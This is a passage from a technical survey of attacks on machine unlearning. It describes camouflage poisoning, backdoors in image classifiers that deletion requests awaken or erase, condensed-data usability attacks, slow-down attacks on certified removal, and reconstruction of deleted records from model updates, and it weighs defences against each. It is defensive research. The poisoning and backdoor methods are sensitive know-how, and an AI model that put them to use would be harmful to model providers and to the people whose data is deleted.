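to the training loss, whatever the model's parameters are. Training therefore finds the same model as it would have without the attacker's data. Deleting the copies leaves the $-y f(x)$ terms with nothing to balance them.

This version is easy to detect because each picture appears twice with contradictory labels. It also depends on having only two classes and this particular loss function. For ordinary image classifiers, Di and colleagues kept every label correct and made faint changes to the pixels instead. In one trial, the target was a picture of a deer that the attacker wanted the model to label "bird". The poison was a set of bird pictures, altered so that training on them made the model more likely to give the target that label. The camouflage was a set of other deer pictures, altered to make "deer" more likely again. No pixel value changed by more than 16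 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person checking the data would probably agree with all the labels.

### Why the usual safeguards do not help

The camouflage samples pass a request check because their hashes match and the person requesting their deletion supplied them. Retrieving the stored originals doesn't help, because they are the camouflage samples.

Exact unlearning does not prevent this attack either, because retraining without the camouflage produces the poisoned model $A(D_{\text{clean}} + D_{\text{poison}})$. Di and colleagues used full retraining in most of their experiments.

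Certified removal has the same problem. Let $T$ be the set of models that misread the target picture, and suppose retraining without the camouflage produces one of them with probability $p$. From the definition of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified removal it follows that

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_{\text{camouflage}}) \in T] \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(p - \delta).$$

If $p = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, the certified algorithm produces a model with the error at least 72% of the time. A stricter certificate raises this minimum towards 80%, making the attack more reliable.

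Di and colleagues did not have the resources to test most approximate methods, but the attack still worked against amnesiac unlearning, in which the provider records the parameter updates from each training batch and later subtracts those that involved the deleted data.

### Results of the camouflage attack

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The poison and the camouflage each made up 0.6% of the training set, or 300 images. Di and colleagues ran five trials on each type of network, with a different target image in each trial. The attack succeeds only if the model classifies the target correctly before the deletion and incorrectly afterwards.

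| Network | Target misread after deletion | Target also read correctly before deletion | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 84.6% | 81.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 85.5% | 83.3% |

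The poison usually worked, but hiding it was harder. If the camouflage fails, the error is present from the start, so the attacker cannot control when it appears.

Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is dangerous, because an attacker can test the attack on their own computer and submit only a version that works. They calculate that ten attempts would raise a 20% chance of success to roughly 90%. This may overestimate the attacker's chances, because the trials differed in their target pictures as well as their random starting points, and some targets may be hard to attack however often the attacker tries. An attacker who needs to target a specific picture, such as one politician's photograph, cannot switch to an easier one.

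Camouflage does not necessarily make the poison less effective. In six further trials with ResNet-18, the attacker controlled 2% of the data. Poisoning succeeded five times when all of that data was poison, and also five times when half was poison and half was camouflage. The camouflage hid the error in four of the five successes where it was used. Camouflage did much worse when there was less of it than poison. With twice as much poison as camouflage, it hid between 20% and 40% of the successful poisonings.

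The attack worked less well on larger images. Di and colleagues tested it on Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet with about 9,000 training images each. They had to alter around 13% of the training set, and the poison still worked in at most half of the trials. Overall accuracy changed by up to seven percentage points, which a provider could notice.

The attacker also needs to know the type of network and be able to compute gradients on a similar trained model. Di and colleagues report that the images still work when the provider's network differs from the one the attacker prepared for.

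### From one picture to a backdoor

A backdoor attacker can target any input that contains the trigger, so they don't have to choose a target picture in advance. Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. For a dormant backdoor, this rate should be low before the deletion and high afterwards.

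*UBA-Inf*, published by Huang, Mao and Zhong in 2024, adds camouflage to an existing type of backdoor. It strengthens the camouflage with influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects the model. *ReVeil* (2025) removes the need for access to the provider's model, since the attacker can prepare both the poison and the camouflage offline. However, it relies on mislabelled images, which a careful provider could find by inspecting the data.

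*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) introduces UNCLEAN, an attack that needs no camouflage in the deletion request. The attacker adds a nearly invisible trigger to training images from the target class and from other classes that look very different, leaving all the labels correct. The model therefore receives conflicting information about which class the trigger indicates. The attacker then asks the provider to unlearn unaltered images from the other classes. This weakens the trigger's association with those classes but preserves its association with the target class.

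In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker altered about 5% of the training data. The attack's success rate was 28.3% before the deletion and between 78.2% and 92.7% afterwards, depending on which of five unlearning methods the provider used. A starting rate of 28.3% is high for a backdoor that is meant to be dormant, and another table in the same paper gives 39.1%. The tests also used drastic forms of unlearning. Fisher forgetting, the most favourable method for the attacker, reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.8% to zero. This would be appropriate for removing a whole class, but it is far more than a provider needs to remove one person's pictures.

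A request to delete unaltered images might also fail a hash check, because the attacker may have submitted only the altered versions for training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, noting that UNCLEAN does not restrict deletion to records that the attacker supplied. When they limited deletion to images the model had trained on and unlearned them with gradient ascent, the success rate rose from 21.3% to only 39.5%.

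Their own attack, from July 2026, meets both requirements. All labels are correct, and the attacker requests the deletion only of records that they submitted. One neural network generates the triggers and another generates the camouflage. The attacker prepares both by simulating the provider's training and unlearning on a local model. On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted 500 backdoor images and 1,500 camouflage images, then requested the deletion of 250 of the camouflage images. When gradient ascent was used for unlearning, the attack's success rate rose from 12.7% to 87.9%.

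Zhao and colleagues tested whether deleting the camouflage was responsible. When they unlearned the unaltered versions of the same 250 images, the success rate rose to only 36.8%. The camouflage therefore matters, but removing its influence cannot alone explain the result. The success rate was 21.8% for a model trained with 1,000 camouflage images instead of 1,500, and 60.7% for one trained with none. Removing the influence of 250 images should therefore leave the rate well below 60.7%, not raise it to 87.9%.

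Gradient ascent is a likely explanation because it makes the model actively worse on the camouflage images, which can push it towards the behaviour they were suppressing. This does not explain the result for SISA, which only retrains on the remaining data. Zhao and colleagues report an increase from 8.9% to 89.0% under SISA with two shards, even though 1,250 camouflage images remained. Other differences between the experiments might account for this, but the SISA result needs independent confirmation.

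### Deleting the evidence

*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, a backdoor that works from the start and that the attacker disables with a deletion request after the attack. Investigators who then test the model may find little wrong with it, which makes the attack harder to discover or trace.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker planted 2,500 altered images, half of all the training images in the target class. Deleting 250 of them reduced the backdoor's success rate from 98.4% to 25.1% with a gradient-based method and to 4.4% with UnrollSGD, which approximates the reversal of earlier training steps. Some of this effect comes from the unlearning method itself, since the success rate of COMBAT, an existing backdoor not designed to be removable, also fell from 98.5% to 17.6% under UnrollSGD. Stronger triggers were harder to erase,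 so the attacker faces a trade-off between strength and removability.

After the deletion, 2,250 altered images remain in the training set, or 4.5% of the data, so more evidence survives than the model's behaviour suggests. In Song and colleagues' tests, poisoning 3% of the data was enough for a success rate of 89.9%. If the provider retrained from scratch on the remaining data, the backdoor would probably return. Exact unlearning, which they did not test, should therefore prevent the attacker from hiding the attack this way. A saved copy of the earlier model would also preserve the evidence.

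The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. The UBA-Inf figures come from tests by Zhao and colleagues, who adapted that attack to use only correct labels.

| Attack | What it newly allows | Unlearning method | Attack success, before → after | Ordinary accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBA-Inf (2024) | Stronger camouflage for existing backdoors | Gradient ascent | 17.4% → 54.1% | 90.4% → 84.6% |
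| | | SISA | 14.7% → 89.3% | 92.2% → 91.0% |
| UNCLEAN (2025) | Deletion requests with only unaltered images | Fisher forgetting | 28.3% → 92.7% | 70.8% → 70.2% |
| Clean-label attack (July 2026) | Correct labels, and deletion of the attacker's own records only | Gradient ascent | 12.7% → 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% |
| | | SISA | 8.9% → 89.0% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
| Revocable backdoor (2025) | Removal of the backdoor after use | Gradient-based | 98.4% → 25.1% | 94.3% → 90.1% |
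| | | UnrollSGD | 98.4% → 4.4% | 94.3% → 82.9% |

All these results come from image classifiers with ten classes, and the two later attacks also worked on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

### Helpful data that does harm when removed

An attacker can also damage a model by withdrawing data that was good for it. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this an unlearning usability attack. The attacker contributes a few synthetic images made by dataset condensation, which compresses what a model could learn from thousands of pictures into a handful. The images have no trigger or false label, and they do not reduce the model's accuracy. The damage occurs when the provider unlearns them at the attacker's request.

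Ma and colleagues planted 100 such images in CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the training set, and then had the provider unlearn them. The model was about 90% accurate before any deletion. The table shows its accuracy after an honest deletion of the same size and after attacks by people who had seen either all of the training data or 2% of it.

| Unlearning method | Honest deletion | Attacker saw all the data | Attacker saw 2% of the data |
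|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | 86.0% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| First-order update | 89.3% | 67.4% | 74.8% |
| Second-order update | 89.6% | 57.5% | 77.6% |

An attacker could see all the data by colluding with the developer, or a small part of it by colluding with other users. Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who had seen none of it and worked from a similar public dataset. For a model that read handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, the attacker built 200 images from MNIST, a set of plain handwritten digits. Deleting them left the model with an accuracy between 69% and 83%, depending on the unlearning method. The same approach was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 1% of the training data, the attack lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points more than an honest deletion did under three of the four methods, and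 by 22 points more under amnesiac unlearning.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the unlearning algorithms cause most of the damage, although they explain it as a loss of information, because the synthetic images summarise so much of the dataset. A model trained on CIFAR-10 without the synthetic images was 89.7% accurate, about the same as the model trained with them. The real images still contain everything the synthetic ones summarise, so a provider that retrained after the deletion would lose almost no accuracy. The approximate methods fail because they damage abilities that the retained data should support. Ma and colleagues describe their attack as independent of the unlearning method, but they claim success only against approximate methods.

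Exact unlearning is therefore a good defence against this attack, but it allows the camouflage attack to work as intended. The choice of unlearning method alone cannot protect against both, so a provider also has to control what enters the training set.

### Comparing the model before and after

Ma and colleagues recommend checking the updated model's accuracy and raising an alarm if it has fallen sharply. This would catch most of the usability attacks.

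The same test would miss the camouflage attack on several of the networks that Di and colleagues used. With ResNet-18, for example, average accuracy was 81.8% before the deletion and 81.9% afterwards. The 2026 clean-label attack is also difficult to detect this way. Under gradient ascent, it reduced accuracy by about ten points, but deleting 250 random images from a clean model reduced it by more than seven. An alarm threshold high enough to ignore that ordinary deletion would leave a margin of only about three points for detecting the attack. Under SISA, the attack reduced accuracy by less than one point.

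A provider could instead run the old and new models on the same inputs and check where their answers differ. This might reveal a backdoor once someone starts using it, because many of the changed answers would belong to the same class. It would help much less against an attack on a single picture, which the provider probably does not have until the attacker uploads it. The provider would also have to keep the old model, which is still influenced by the deleted data. None of these papers tests the approach.

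### Monitoring the unlearning process

Ma and colleagues also propose monitoring deletions while they run. They found that their synthetic images were harder to unlearn than ordinary ones, since they had to alter the synthetic images much more before a trained model responded to them as if it had never seen them. A provider could measure how much computation deleting each record takes, or how much the record's loss changes, and send unusual cases to a person for review.

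They suggest this defence but do not report its detection or false-alarm rate. False alarms could be a serious problem because unusual honest data may also be hard to unlearn. A rare medical scan, for example, may have strongly affected the model because nothing else in the training set resembles it. The patient would have a good reason to want it deleted, and the check might delay the request.

It is also unclear whether this would work against newer attacks. Zhao and colleagues do not report how hard their camouflage images are to unlearn compared with ordinary images. Arazzi and colleagues found that UNCLEAN's success rate rises steadily during unlearning, but a provider can measure that rate only if it already knows the trigger.

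### Looking for unusual gradients within a class

Another possible defence is to compare the gradients of training images that share a label. Most pictures of deer should push the model's parameters in similar directions. A few that push in a very different direction may be poisoned, even if they look normal.

This is a reasonable idea for camouflage attacks because they depend on gradients. In *Hidden Poison*, the poison has to pull the model towards the wrong answer on the target, and the camouflage has to pull it back. In the 2026 attack, the attacker makes the camouflage gradients oppose the effect of the trigger. Di and colleagues acknowledge that defences against the poisoning method they borrowed could also work against their attack, but add that an attacker could switch to another method.

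The camouflage would probably be harder to find than the poison. The camouflage for a deer picture is a set of deer pictures that help the model recognise a deer, as normal training data does. In the 2026 attack, the camouflage comes from classes other than the target class, so each class may contain only a few suspicious images. Zhao and colleagues did not test this defence. An attacker who expected it could also look for images whose gradients blend in with the rest of the class, though this would weaken the attack somewhat.

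### Screening the data and scanning the model

Existing screening tools perform poorly against these attacks. Ma and colleagues tested four methods that identify poisoned examples by their unusual internal features or predictions. The methods caught between 57.5% and 100% of the images from three older backdoor attacks, but none of the synthetic images. A fifth method, which trains a separate model to expose poisoned data, also found none. This is unsurprising because the tools are designed to find harmful data, and the synthetic images are useful training data.

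Di and colleagues found that the internal features of their poison and camouflage images had similar distributions, and they conclude that filters based on those features would not remove the images. Partial screening may not be enough either. When they randomly removed 30% of the poison and 30% of the camouflage, the poison still worked in all five trials and the camouflage hid it in four. With 40% removed, the poison worked in only one trial.

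Arazzi and colleagues tested three backdoor defences against UNCLEAN before the deletion, with mixed results. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the model favour one class, but it never identified the right class. Cognitive Distillation looks for the parts of an image that determine the model's answer. It removed some of the altered images but had little effect on the attack. I-BAU was the most successful. It makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input without trying to identify the trigger. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate after deletion from 92.7% to 59.4%, which is still twice the rate before deletion.

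Zhao and colleagues tested two other defences against their 2026 attack. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs, weakened the active backdoor only when it also badly damaged the model's normal accuracy. STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously stable, could not reliably separate triggered inputs from clean ones before or after the deletion.

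The timing of a scan matters as much as the tool. A scan before the deletion may find nothing because the backdoor is dormant, so the provider should scan every updated model again. For a revocable backdoor, a scan after the deletion is too late, so the provider also needs the earlier results. Few providers are likely to run a full set of backdoor tests before and after each deletion, but they could do so for batches of requests.

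When a contributor asks to delete part of their data, the provider could also review the rest or leave it out of the updated model. The camouflage attack works only if the poison stays in the training set after the camouflage is removed, so this would stop the attack in its simplest form, but it would also lose some useful data from honest users. An attacker could respond by submitting the poison and the camouflage through separate accounts, so the provider would need a reliable way to tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

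## Deletion requests that force costly retraining

Attackers can also plant data that makes deletion take more computation. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) designed training examples that barely affect a model's accuracy but force the provider to retrain from scratch sooner when it deletes them. They compare this to a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a website with traffic until it cannot serve its users.

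The attack targets the certified removal scheme of Guo and colleagues, which handles most deletions with a quick parameter update and retrains only when too much error has built up. In three of their tests, retraining took about 260 to 880 times as long as a quick update. An attacker who can trigger retraining more often eliminates much of the time saved.

### The error budget

The noise that the provider adds during training can hide the residual gradients from quick updates only up to a certain size. The provider therefore keeps a running total of the residuals and retrains once it exceeds the budget

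$$\beta_{\max} = \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the parameters of the certificate. More noise gives a larger budget and a stricter certificate gives a smaller one. With the settings that Marchant and colleagues used in most experiments ($\sigma = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-4}$), the budget is about 2.28. Retraining resets the total to zero.

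The running total uses an upper bound on each residual. If a deletion changes the parameters by $u = H^{-1}\Delta$, it adds

$$\gamma \,\|X\|_2 \,\|u\|_2 \,\|Xu\|_2$$

to the total. Here $X$ is the matrix of remaining training records, and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. Because $u$ appears twice, the bound grows with the square of the parameter change. A record whose deletion moves the parameters five times as far in the same direction uses up 25 times as much of the budget.

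If the budget is 1 and an ordinary deletion uses 0.01 of it, the provider can carry out about 100 deletions before it has to retrain. If deleting each of an attacker's records uses 0.25, it can carry out only four. If retraining takes as much compute as 1,000 quick updates, the average compute per deletion rises from about 11 updates to about 200.

### How the attacker prepares the records

The attacker contributes data through one or more accounts and later asks the provider to delete it. To prepare the data, Marchant and colleagues start with ordinary records and leave the labels unchanged. They calculate how changing each feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, would affect the computation needed to delete the record. They then adjust the features to increase that computation and undo any change that exceeds a set limit. Ten rounds of these steps are enough to prepare the data.

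The formula for $u$ shows which records are hard to delete. $\Delta$ is large when the model fits a record poorly, and $H^{-1}$ magnifies changes in directions where the other records barely constrain the parameters. An unusual record can have both properties without any tampering. When Guo and colleagues ranked handwritten 3s and 8s by the size of $u$, the highest-ranked digits had odd shapes.

The poisoned records also change the model from which the attacker calculates their influence. To account for this, the attacker would have to retrain the model during the search. Marchant and colleagues found that the attacker can ignore the effect and maximise the length of $u$. In one test, this shortcut reduced the time needed to prepare the attack from 39 seconds to 9, and the provider had to retrain after about eight deletions instead of seven.

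Like camouflage samples, the records pass a request check. Testing the model's accuracy does not reveal them either, because they changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at the standard settings.

### How often the provider had to retrain

Marchant and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression models trained on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Binary-MNIST (only the 3s and 8s from MNIST), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and HAR (sensor readings from six human activities). The table compares deletions of ordinary and poisoned records, averaged over 100 runs.

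| Dataset | Deletions before the first retraining, ordinary → poisoned | Share of deletions that triggered retraining, ordinary → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 → 18.5 | 1.27% → 4.43% |
| Binary-MNIST | 132 → 8.15 | 0.66% → 7.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 → 38.9 | 0.78% → 2.18% |
| HAR | 42.2 → 8.95 | 2.37% → 9.37% |

The attacker needed only 20 to 50 poisoned records to trigger the first retraining. The last column comes from longer runs with 500 poisoned records, about 4% of the Binary-MNIST training set. In these runs, the attack became somewhat more effective as the deletions went on. The attacker had designed the records for a model trained without them, and each deletion brought the provider's model closer to such a model.

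The attacker in these tests knew the other users' data and the model's parameters, but an attacker who knew only the type of model and used similar data did about as well. This weaker attacker forced the first retraining after 7.88 deletions on Binary-MNIST and 19.0 on MNIST. The similar data came from the test set of the same dataset, though, and a real attacker might not find such a close match.

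The poisoned images may also be easier to spot than these results suggest. The standard limit allowed a total change equivalent to turning 39 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white. With a limit one-tenth as large, the provider could carry out about 72 deletions before retraining, compared with 131 for unaltered images.

The damage was small in absolute terms. On Binary-MNIST, the attack raised the number of retrainings in 500 deletions from about three to 38. Guo and colleagues needed 15.6 seconds to train a model on this task, so 38 retrainings would take about ten minutes. Even under attack, the provider handled more than 92% of the deletions with a quick update. The attack would matter far more for a model that takes weeks to train, but this certified removal scheme does not cover deep networks trained entirely on private data.

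### Spreading requests across shards

SISA, the sharded retraining method of Bourtoule and colleagues, has a related weakness. The amount of retraining a deletion requires depends only on where the record is stored, so an attacker gains nothing by altering images but could gain by choosing which records to delete.

Suppose the provider has 20 shards and collects 20 requests before acting on them. Requests for randomly placed records affect about 13 shards on average. If the attacker has one record in each shard, the provider has to retrain all 20. If each record is also in the first slice of its shard, the provider can't use any saved checkpoints and has to repeat the entire training run. Bourtoule and colleagues describe evenly distributed random requests as the worst case for their method, but these deliberately spread requests would be worse.

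The attacker's advantage is still limited. Reaching 20 shards instead of 13 increases the number of retrained models by a little over half, and choosing the first slice instead of a random one increases the work within a shard by about half. A provider that handles each request immediately retrains one shard model per request, however the requests are spread. In certified removal, by contrast, a single poisoned record can use up as much of the budget as many ordinary ones.

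The attacker also has to know which shards hold the records, and a provider can hide this by assigning records at random and keeping the assignment secret. An attacker without that knowledge would need about 72 deletions on average to reach all 20 shards. Keeping each user's data in one shard would also help, unless the attacker has several accounts.

Some improvements to SISA could make this attack easier. Bourtoule and colleagues propose a version for providers that can predict who will request deletions, for example because people in some countries are more concerned about privacy. The provider arranges the data so that the likely deletions require little retraining. An attacker could pose as a user from a country with few requests and have their records placed where deletion requires the most retraining. Because retraining cascades in *IDSISA*, an attacker would also have a reason to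 target its most influential shards.

There appear to be no published experiments with deliberately spread requests. The closest work is *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies requesters who know the full training set or adapt to earlier updates. However, its worst-case requester tries to reduce the model's performance, and the paper does not cover the provider's computing costs.

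### Limiting the cost

Batching caps the number of retrainings. A provider that processes deletions once a week retrains at most 52 times a year, whatever the requests contain. With SISA, each shard model is retrained at most once per batch.

Batching deletions does not make the error budget last longer. In Guo and colleagues' worst-case analysis, the residual grows with the square of the batch size, so deleting ten records together could use 100 times as much of the budget as deleting one. In their experiments, it grew roughly linearly, about as much as with separate deletions. The main drawback of batching is delay, which also affects privacy. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay".

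Rate limits are harder to justify. A cap on deletions per account would slow down an attacker with one account, but it would obstruct an honest user who wants to remove thousands of photographs, and an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts. A provider could instead limit how much of the error budget each account uses, since it already calculates this for every deletion. It would carry out deletions that use little of the budget immediately and save the others for the next scheduled retraining. People with unusual data would then wait longest, as with monitoring for records that are hard to unlearn.

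Larger noise increases the budget directly, but it works only together with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small and makes the model less sensitive to single records. Marchant and colleagues varied both on Binary-MNIST:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Regularisation $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Ordinary deletions before retraining | Poisoned deletions before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.80 | 0 |
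| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 512 |

In the second row, the attack did the most damage over the longer runs, where 53.6% of poisoned deletions triggered retraining, compared with 5.65% of ordinary ones. In the third row, the noise is high, but the regularisation is so weak that even ordinary deletions always trigger retraining. The settings in the last row protect well but lose about three percentage points compared with the row above. The loss can be larger on other tasks. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, Guo and colleagues had to accept a fall from 88.6% to 83.3% to support more than 10,000 deletions.

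Outlier screening is meant to keep records that take a lot of computation to delete out of the training set, but Marchant and colleagues doubt that standard anomaly detection would find small changes to normal data. Screening for records with a large influence on the model would address the attack more directly, but it would also remove some legitimate records. Removing the oddly shaped digits, for example, would probably make the model worse at reading unusual handwriting.

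A provider could also choose a method that needs the same amount of computation whatever the data. Least-squares regression, for example, leaves no residual and so has no budget to use up. For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues give a simpler bound on the residual that is the same for every record, so an attacker cannot influence it. But this bound is far too loose to be useful here. At Marchant and colleagues' standard settings, each deletion from Binary-MNIST would add more than 80 to the total, and the budget is only 2.28, so the provider would have to retrain every time.

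Other methods run for a fixed number of steps and never retrain. Marchant and colleagues expect these methods to avoid the slow-down, but a poisoned record might then leave the deletion incomplete or the model in an unpredictable state. Lu and colleagues propose a system that learns from only a small part of its data. Most deletions would then require almost no computation, though an attacker could try to design records that the system would select for training.

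### Little evidence for large models

No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to demonstrate an attack that increases the computation needed to delete data from large language models. The earlier survey by Liu and colleagues cites only *Hard to Forget* for slow-down attacks of any kind. *FIT to Forget* considers a flood of deletion requests, but as a threat to the model's abilities rather than to the provider's computing budget.

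*FIT to Forget* uses approximate updates to handle such streams, and tests them with up to 300 successive requests and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its safeguards against this damage take computing time. The system compares each piece of a request with earlier requests and runs an extra test on any piece that looks similar. It then switches off the model's layers one at a time to find which ones to update. An attacker could try to increase this work with long requests that closely resemble earlier ones, although the system saves time by discarding pieces it finds redundant.

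*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) shows that a form of exact deletion is possible in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The provider replays part of the original training without the deleted records, which requires suitable checkpoints and logs from the first run. In a test that deleted a random 5% of the data, the replay reproduced the intended model exactly. If a replay has to begin before the model first used the deleted record, records from early in training will take the most computation to delete, as they do in SISA. An attacker who could influence the order of the training data might exploit this.

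Newer methods for smaller models also do not solve the problem. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) describes a shortcut based on the similarity between records. The paper assumes that an attacker cannot design features that distort the similarity calculation, but the slow-down attack works by designing features.

Unlearning can be slow even without an attack. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) measured how long eight successive requests took, each covering 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The standard version of the method took longer than retraining after every request, mainly because the provider first had to train a set of shadow models. A faster version took 461 seconds in total, compared with roughly 9,850 for retraining.

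## Recovering deleted data by comparing the model before and after

A deletion can expose the person who asked for it. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of its ten employees, €50,000. One of them leaves, and the firm publishes the new average, €49,000. Neither average reveals her salary by itself, but anyone who saw both can subtract the new salary total from the old one and find that she earned €500,000 − €441,000 = €59,000.

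An attacker can learn about a training record by comparing two versions of a model, one trained with the record and one without it. Attackers who already have the record can test whether the provider deleted it, and others can sometimes reconstruct it.

### Testing whether a record was deleted

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the original training set and later removed. If the model predicts drug doses for a particular disease, a positive answer reveals that the patient has the disease. It also reveals that somebody requested the deletion.

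The attacker sends the record to the old model and later to the new one. Each returns a list of class probabilities, $p$ and $p'$. Chen and colleagues tried five ways to combine them:

- join the two lists end to end
- sort the classes by the old model's confidence, put the new list in the same order, and join the lists
- subtract one list from the other, $p - p'$
- subtract them after the same sorting
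- calculate the distance $\|p - p'\|$, a single number

To train a classifier on these features, the attacker deletes records from their own shadow models and notes how the outputs for those records change. For comparison, the attacker also notes how the outputs change for records that were never in the training set.

Sorting improved the results. Joining the lists worked better on models that overfit, meaning they perform much better on their training data than on new data, while subtraction worked better on models that generalise well. Models that generalise well are about equally confident on training data and new data, so an attacker can learn little from the old answer alone but can still detect the deletion from the change in the answer.

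In the main experiments, the provider trained each model on 5,000 records, then deleted one and retrained from scratch. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the training set (0.5 is chance).

| Dataset | Model | Old model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | Logistic regression | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| Adult | Decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
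| Adult | Small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Insta-NY (Instagram data) | Logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | Small image classifier | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Deletion increased the leakage in every case, but attack accuracy stayed close to chance on two of the neural networks. Some of the largest increases were in models on which ordinary membership inference fails completely. Decision trees are especially exposed because removing one record can change the tree's structure.

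The attacker doesn't need data from the same source as the target model's training data. Shadow models trained on Instagram data from New York worked almost as well against decision trees trained on data from Los Angeles, with an AUC of 0.931. Deleting several records together gives some protection. Deleting ten of the 5,000 records at once lowered the AUC against logistic regression from 0.972 to 0.842. The attack was also weaker against SISA, which averages the outputs of several models and so dilutes the effect of one record. People whose records stay in the training set also lose some privacy, though much less.

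### Why linear regression reveals the record

With linear regression, an attacker who has both sets of parameters can recover the record itself. Let $A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, summed over all the training data. Least-squares training finds the parameters $\theta$ that satisfy

$$A\theta = \sum_i x_i y_i.$$

If the provider deletes the record $(x, y)$ and retrains, the new parameters $\theta'$ satisfy

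$$(A - xx^\top)\theta' = \sum_i x_i y_i - xy.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$A(\theta - \theta') = x\,(y - x^\top\theta').$$

The bracket is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. The left-hand side is therefore a multiple of $x$.

For example, take three training points: $(1,0)$ with the value 1, $(0,1)$ with the value 2, and $(1,1)$ with the value 6. Training gives $\theta = (2,3)$. After the deletion of the third point, retraining gives $\theta' = (1,2)$. Then

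$$A(\theta - \theta') = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is three times the deleted point. The new model predicts 3 for that point and the true value is 6, so the error is also 3.

This reveals the direction of $x$ but not its length. A deleted point $(0.5, 0.5)$ with the value 7.5 would have produced the same result. But most regression models include an intercept, which works like an extra feature that always equals 1. If the calculation gives $(6, 12, 3)$ and the last entry belongs to the intercept, the attacker divides by 3 to get $(2, 4, 1)$.

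The division also cancels the error term, so even a tiny change in the parameters can reveal the record, as long as the attacker has the parameters at full precision. The method fails only if the new model predicts the deleted record perfectly, because then the parameters do not change.

### Reconstruction from other simple models

The attacker normally can't compute $A$ because it depends on everyone's private data. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) estimated it from public records drawn from the same population. They tested the attack on 2018 census survey data from New York, California and Texas, with models that predicted income. They deleted one record at a time, retrained the model fully, and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. Ordinary membership inference on the same kind of model was close to random guessing.

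Logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind, but Bertran and colleagues run the Newton step from certified removal backwards. They start with the parameter change and estimate the deleted record's gradient $\Delta$:

$$\Delta \approx H(\theta' - \theta).$$

For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on the deleted record is a multiple of the record's feature vector. With several classes, the gradient also reveals the label, because it is negative for the correct class's intercept and positive for the other intercepts.

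Bertran and colleagues also attacked image classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of these classifiers first passed each image through 4,096 fixed random features. For those, the attacker recovers the features and then searches for an image that produces them. The recovered images were closer to the deleted ones than two simple guesses, the average public image and the public image on which the two models disagreed most. Against an income classifier that used a support vector machine with random features, the attack did only about as well as picking the public record on which the two models disagreed most.

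The CIFAR-10 classifiers were at most 50.4% accurate, so few companies would use them. But many companies train only the last layer of a large pre-trained network on their own data. That layer is a simple model of this kind, and retraining it perfectly does not prevent the attack.

### Recovering images from neural networks

In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider a company that hosts a neural network for its developer and receives the model's parameters from before and after unlearning. The company treats the difference between the two sets of parameters as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient. To reconstruct that image, it starts with a random image and adjusts its pixels until its gradient points in the same direction as the estimate.

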